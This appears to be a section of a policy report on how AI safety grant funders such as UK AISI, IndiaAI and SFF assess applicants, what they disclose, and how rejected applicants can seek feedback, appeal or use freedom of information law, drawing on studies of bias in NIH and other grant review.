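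Most other studies have similar results. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* covers 15 years of the same Canadian funder's earlier schemes. Women were 11% less likely than men to win a research grant and 25% less likely to win a personnel award, which supports a person's career. *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* reports that men applying for early-career grants in the Netherlands got better marks than women as researchers, but not for their proposals. But *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports equal success rates for men and women in the European Research Council's Starting Grants from 2015 to 2020, even though that scheme also judges the applicant.

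AI safety funders formally consider applicants' records, AISI through its capacity criterion and IndiaAI through its focus on institutions' track records. If funders rely more on these records because AI can now write good proposals, they may widen the gender gap. They could reduce this risk by asking only whether the team can do the project, without giving extra credit for fame.

### Ethnicity and institution at NIH

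Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were 55% as likely as white scientists to win NIH research funding. Part of the gap comes from what applicants study, because success rates range from about 10% to nearly 30% across the NIH institutes that fund different subjects. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of an NIH test of whether hiding applicants' identities would narrow the gap in scores.

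The study used 400 real applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar earlier scores and other characteristics, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. Staff made a copy of each application without names, institutions or other identifying details. Three new reviewers then scored the original, and three others scored the copy.

| Average score (1 is best, 9 is worst) | Identity visible | Identity removed |
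|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White applicants, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White applicants, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Removing identities roughly halved the gap, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores hardly changed. The main test, which the researchers had registered in advance, compared the matched groups and was not statistically significant. A second test, which used the random group, was significant, but they hadn't registered it.

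There are two plausible reasons why white applicants did worse under anonymous review. Reviewers may have given well-known scientists and institutions too much credit when they could see the names, in which case anonymity makes review fairer. Or removing the names may have made applications harder to follow, because applicants had expected reviewers to know who they were. For example, a leading expert in a technique might not bother to describe it in detail. That effect would disappear once applicants knew the review would be anonymous.

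Another experiment put typically Black or white names on NIH applications and found little or no racial or gender bias in the initial reviews. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that the researchers didn't systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the purpose of the study. Reviewers who had guessed it might have tried to appear fair.

Nakamura and colleagues found a larger gap by institution. Applications from institutions in the lowest fifth for NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse, after adjusting for race, career stage and other factors. Applicants there may have had weaker facilities or less help with writing, so the gap isn't necessarily due to prejudice. Reviewers also gave worse scores to applicants they believed came from poorly funded institutions. But they made that guess after scoring, and may have assumed that a proposal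 they disliked came from a weaker institution.

### What anonymity would hide

Anonymous review is hard in a small field. Even after applications were carefully edited to hide who wrote them, NIH reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group 22% of the time. The figure would probably be higher in AI safety, which has fewer researchers, many of whom post early results online. Editing and checking took four to 12 hours per application, which would come to 3,200 to 9,600 hours for 800 applications. AISI's forms are much shorter than NIH's, and applicants could leave out their own names, so the editing time need not be a serious obstacle.

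A more important problem is that a safety funder needs some of the hidden information. A team's record helps show whether it can finish the project. The funder also needs to know how the team handles dangerous material. If a project will produce a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards, the funder should ask who will have access to it, where the team will store it and whether the host has had security failures before. It can't check the answers without knowing who the applicants are. Reviewers also can't declare ties to applicants whose names they haven't seen.

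Funders could solve most of this by hiding applicants' identities only at first. AISI's expression of interest already separates the list of earlier work from the project description. Reviewers could score relevance and innovation without names, and AISI could lock those scores before revealing the team. Reviewers would then mark feasibility and capacity each as pass or fail, so that a famous name couldn't raise a mediocre idea's score. Officials who do no scoring could use the names from the start to check for conflicts of interest, and could review security before any award. AISI should also ask reviewers to guess the applicant's identity after the first scores. If most guess correctly, the anonymous stage is not worth keeping.

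## What funders publish and how a decision can be challenged

AI safety funders usually publish their rules before a call for proposals and the winners afterwards, but they publish very little about how they chose. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and can usually challenge only how the funder ran the process. Freedom of information laws are the best way to find out more about a government funder, but they don't apply to private donors.

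### What each programme has published

The table compares four AI safety programmes with NIH, which funds medical research and discloses much more. "Not found" means a search turned up no public document with the information, though the funder may have published one.

| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants | India, first two calls | SFF, 2025 round | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | five | four | five for the first call, not found for the second | mostly each recommender's own judgement | yes |
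| Weights | not found | not found | not found | not found | none; reviewers give one overall score |
| Number of applications | 800+ | 300+ | 2,000+ and 400+ | not found | yes |
| Panel members | not found | chair only | not found | 9 of 12 recommenders | normally |
| Declared interests | not found | not found | not found | shared within the group | not found |
| Scores | not found | not found | not found | not found | sent to the applicant |
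| Award amounts | total and range | upper limit | not found | every recommendation | every grant |
| Reasons for rejection | no individual feedback | not found | not found | no feedback | reviews sent to the applicant |
| Project results | not found | not found | not found | not generally tracked | papers linked to grants |

None of the four AI safety programmes appears to publish even anonymised scores, so outsiders can't measure how much reviewers agreed or how narrowly the best rejected proposal missed funding. Where a programme doesn't name its panel members, outsiders also can't check them for ties to applicants. UK AISI names the Alignment Project's funders and expert advisers, but not the members of its assessment panel or selection board.

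NIH lists every grant in RePORTER, a public database, with a summary of the project, the lead scientist, the amount and the resulting papers. Qian and colleagues could study AI use in awards because US agencies publish their records this way. NIH doesn't publish rejected applications, but it sends each applicant the reviewers' comments.

It is hard to tell exactly how many projects the Alignment Project has funded. In February 2026, UK AISI announced 60 awards and linked to a list of winners. By August, it was describing "over 60" projects. It may have added a few, or the later figure may be imprecise. A dated list with the amount of each grant would settle the question.

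SFF publishes detailed results, while some other foundations disclose more before anyone applies than after they decide. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* explains what the foundation looks for in its $10 million call, what it won't fund and who its advisers are. The foundation promises a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. Foresight Institute tells applicants that its own staff read proposals first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. This information helps people decide whether to apply, but doesn't let anyone check the decisions afterwards.

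### Public answers but no individual feedback

The Alignment Project treated applicants equally while the call was open. If a private answer could give an applicant an unfair advantage, the AI Security Institute removed the details of that applicant's project and published a general answer. It dated each version of the document and put a recording of its webinar online. It used the same system for the Challenge Fund.

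Public answers are especially useful to applicants without contacts at AISI, because well-connected applicants might be able to get the same information privately. For example, everyone could read that asking for more money would not reduce their chances if they justified it, and that the institute had no preference between large teams and single researchers.

A general answer may not help an applicant in an unusual position, such as a charity that sells some of its work. The institute also stopped taking questions four weeks before the deadline, so anyone who found the call after that could not ask any.

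AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. It told them they could submit revised proposals in a future round, but that it would reject exact copies. Most therefore had to change their proposals without knowing why AISI had rejected them.

Writing feedback for the 700 or so applicants who weren't shortlisted would have taken about 117 hours, at ten minutes each. But an application had to pass all five criteria, so reviewers may already have recorded which ones it failed. If so, AISI could have sent each applicant those results automatically.

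Even this feedback could mislead applicants, who might drop a good idea because one reviewer out of three failed it on innovation. AISI could avoid this by saying how many reviewers failed the proposal on each criterion. If only one of the three did, the applicant may just need to explain the idea more clearly, but if all three did, the proposal probably needs a different idea.

### The cancelled second round

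In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) didn't hold it. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect the round and invited them to email for updates. By August, AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

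AISI gave no reason in its notice. The first round may have used the whole fund. AISI was also moving to a new department that summer, and the new department might well have wanted to review spending plans before opening a large call. Both explanations fit the timing, but neither is confirmed.

The change probably wasted some people's work. The first round left about 740 applicants without a grant. If a fifth of them had each spent five days preparing for the next round, the total would be 740 days, or more than three years of full-time work. Some could send their proposals elsewhere, but a proposal written for AISI's priorities may not suit other funders.

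This is also the second time UK AISI has raised hopes of a follow-up. Before its first grant scheme opened, it wrote that it would invite later bids for more substantial projects on systemic safety. In May 2026, its grants page listed the 20 original projects as still under way and mentioned no later call. Rejected applicants to that scheme and to the Challenge Fund were encouraged to apply to the Alignment Project, which is now closed too.

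No direct replacement had appeared by the autumn, and in October the AI Security Institute (AISI) featured no new grant call on its home page. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for AISI, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), this money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. Some of it could pay for outside research, although the announcement doesn't mention grants.

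Two other parts of the package overlap with AI safety. The government is putting £25 million into a challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity innovators in the UK. It is also adding £60 million to a scheme that buys new solutions for health, care and AI security, according to HM Treasury. Neither looks well suited to a mathematician abroad with a theory of alignment. UKRI's call on explainable AI was closer in subject, but it closed in October.

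Funders need to be able to change their plans, and opening a call without the money to pay for it would be worse than changing plans. They can still make the uncertainty clear. UKRI's *Future research and innovation funding opportunities* lists planned calls by the month UKRI expects to open them. AISI could keep a similar list and mark whether each call has an approved budget. If a plan changed, it could email everyone who had asked for updates to explain why.

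### Complaints and appeals

Research funders commonly let applicants appeal against the process but not against the reviewers' judgement. At NIH, for example, an applicant can appeal if there is evidence that a reviewer was biased or had a conflict of interest, that the panel lacked the right expertise, or that a factual mistake may have substantially changed the result. Disagreeing with the reviewers' scientific opinion isn't enough. A successful appeal leads only to a new review of the same application.

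Restricting appeals on the merits frustrates applicants, but it is reasonable because panels often disagree about the same proposal. Many proposals just below the funding line would win if a second panel read them, so an appeal on the merits would be little more than another try. It would also mostly help people with the time and confidence to ask for one. Funders can deal with factual mistakes more fairly by letting every shortlisted applicant reply to the reviewers before the decision.

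AISI doesn't mention an appeal in its public answers about the Alignment Project. It gives an email address for applicants with concerns about their Research Sponsor, but this is useful only to shortlisted applicants. A rejected applicant can still complain to the department responsible for AISI. After that, an MP can refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by government. The applicant could also seek judicial review, usually within three months. The court would consider whether the decision was lawful, fair and rational, not whether the proposal was good. The legal costs could exceed a small grant.

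Grantees may also need a way to challenge decisions. Under the Challenge Fund's standard terms, AISI pays at the end of the project, once it has approved the final report, though it may agree to pay part of the money at earlier milestones. A university could therefore spend £200,000 before learning that AISI was unhappy with the results. In the Alignment Project, a team that can't finish its work faces a formal review, which can end the funding or lead to a demand for a partial refund. Neither programme's published guidance explains how to contest such a decision. This is a bigger gap than the lack of appeals for rejected applicants, because the grantee may already have spent the money.

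### Freedom of information requests

Anyone in any country can ask a UK public authority for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The authority normally has 20 working days to answer. If it refuses, the person can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and finally go to a tribunal. AISI is part of a government department, so the Act applies to it. The government chose to leave ARIA out of the Act when it created the agency, so people who want to know why ARIA picked a project depend on what ARIA publishes, such as its page on the teams it funds.

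A freedom of information request should be narrow, because a government department can refuse one that would cost more than £600 to answer, which is 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. If finding the scores took five minutes per application, a request covering all 800 applications would take about 67 hours, and AISI could refuse it. A request covering only the 101 full proposals would take less than nine hours. Asking for scores without names also avoids most arguments about privacy.

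The Act lets authorities withhold some information, including trade secrets, personal data and advice that officials or reviewers might give less frankly if it became public. In the US case *Washington Research Project v. Department of Health, Education and Welfare* (1974), a nonprofit asked for records on government-funded studies of drugs for children with behaviour and learning problems. The appeals court ruled that the government had to release the funded applications, because an academic scientist's research design was not a trade secret. But the government could withhold the reviewers' reports as internal advice. A UK tribunal wouldn't be bound by this ruling, and a company's proposal would have stronger protection than an academic's.

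Rejected applicants in the UK may learn more by using data protection law, which lets people ask for information about themselves. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled in Peter Nowak's case that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. UK law developed from the same rules. A reviewer's opinion that a named researcher lacks experience looks similar, so the researcher could reasonably ask to see it, although comments purely about the method might not count as personal data.

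In India, the Right to Information Act 2005 gives citizens similar rights, and public authorities must normally answer requests within 30 days. The Act also requires them to give reasons for administrative decisions to the people affected. A rejected applicant to a Safe and Trusted AI call could cite this duty when asking why the proposal was turned down.

In *Central Board of Secondary Education v. Aditya Bandopadhyay* (2011), India's Supreme Court ruled that students could inspect their marked exam papers but could not learn who had marked them. Grant reviews differ from exam papers, so the ruling doesn't settle what IndiaAI must release, but it shows that a public body can release an assessment without naming the assessor.

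Private foundations don't have to answer such requests. US private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, but they don't have to explain their choices. A wealthy individual who gives money directly doesn't even have to publish a list.

### Parliamentary questions and audits

Members of parliament can ask ministers questions that an applicant can't. In December 2024, Derek O'Brien, a member of India's upper house, asked whether the planned AI Safety Institute would be an adviser or a regulator, and whether the government had settled how to select its members. The minister's reply, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes the IndiaAI Mission at length and lists the eight projects from the first Safe and Trusted AI call. It doesn't say whether the government had a procedure for selecting the institute's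 members.

O'Brien therefore got a list he hadn't asked for and no clear answer to his question. The list is still useful because it gives the title of each project and all the partners. Three of the eight projects include the Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government standards body. The center is a natural partner for work such as testing AI systems for fairness, so there may be nothing wrong with this. But it would have been a conflict of interest if the center's staff had also advised on the selection, and the ministry hasn't published who the advisers were. O'Brien could ask a follow-up question about who sat on the committee and how much each grant was worth.

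Parliamentary questions work best when they are specific. A minister can answer a broad question with a list of achievements, but it is harder to avoid a question like "How many of the committee's members withdrew from a decision?"

Auditors can see far more than an MP or an applicant, including scores, minutes and declarations of interest. The UK's National Audit Office can examine whether a department spent its money well, but can't question the policy's aims. India's Comptroller and Auditor General also audits government spending. Neither appears to have published an audit of an AI safety grant call. These programmes are small by government standards, so a full investigation may never be worthwhile. An auditor could check a random sample of 20 decisions for missing scores, late changes to the ranking and undeclared interests. Applicants can't order an audit, and an audit two years after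 a decision wouldn't restore a lost grant.

### How much secrecy do funders need?

Funders have good reasons to keep some things secret, but most of them justify withholding much less than AI safety funders do now.

Applicants need to protect their ideas, especially if they are rejected and plan to apply elsewhere. Companies may also have to describe products their competitors don't know about. A funder can address both concerns by keeping rejected proposals private and publishing a short summary of each funded one. It could ask every applicant to write this summary in the application form, so nobody has to edit a confidential document later. For rejected proposals, it could publish totals by theme, country and type of organisation.

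Some proposals describe methods that could help an attacker, but their titles are usually safe to publish. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees who share more than $5 million, and one of the projects, at the California Institute of Technology, uses AI to detect biological threats. From the title, the public can learn what the money is for without learning how to build or hide such a threat. If even a title would be risky, the funder could publish the number and total value of its secret awards and let an auditor read the files.

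Reviewers may write less honestly if applicants know who they are. The best evidence comes from journals. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal. Asking reviewers to reveal their names to authors made no significant difference to the quality of their reviews, but 35% of those asked declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. A similar rise in refusals would be a serious problem for a funder that already struggles to find reviewers.

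Publishing reviews without names seems to do less harm than naming the reviewers. Bravo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, found that publishing reports had no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to take part, their recommendations or how long they took. Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to let the journals publish their names. Grant reviewers may be more cautious, since they are deciding who gets money and may later need favours from people in the same field. But the evidence supports sending applicants anonymous comments, and gives funders little reason to hide the overall spread of scores.

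There is less evidence on whether disclosure makes applicants trust a funder more. In its surveys, the Volkswagen Foundation asked people about a new method of review, not about how much it told them. AISI could test this by sending a random half of its rejected applicants their results on each criterion, then asking all rejected applicants whether they thought the decision was fair and whether they would apply again.

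Applicants might also lobby named panel members beforehand or blame them afterwards. A funder can prevent the lobbying by naming the panel only after the decision, and reduce the blame by not revealing who assessed which proposal. On a small panel, people could still guess. If there is only one mathematician, for example, applicants whose proofs were rejected will know who assessed them. In that case, the funder could publish one list each year covering several calls. There is less reason to withhold the chair's name, because the chair speaks for the whole panel. The UK government named the chair of the Fundamental AI Research Lab panel when it opened the call, as Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* reported. Naming people early also lets applicants point out conflicts of interest while there is still time to act.

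The risk that applicants would exploit published weights is the weakest argument for keeping them secret. Applicants already tailor their proposals to published criteria, and experienced ones can often guess the weights from earlier winners, so publishing the weights gives newcomers the same information. If applicants know that innovation counts for 40% of the score, they will certainly write more about it, which AI tools make easy. They may also propose more innovative projects, which is presumably what the funder wanted when it chose that weight. A funder worried about empty claims could publish the weights but withhold the worked examples it gives reviewers until the call closes.
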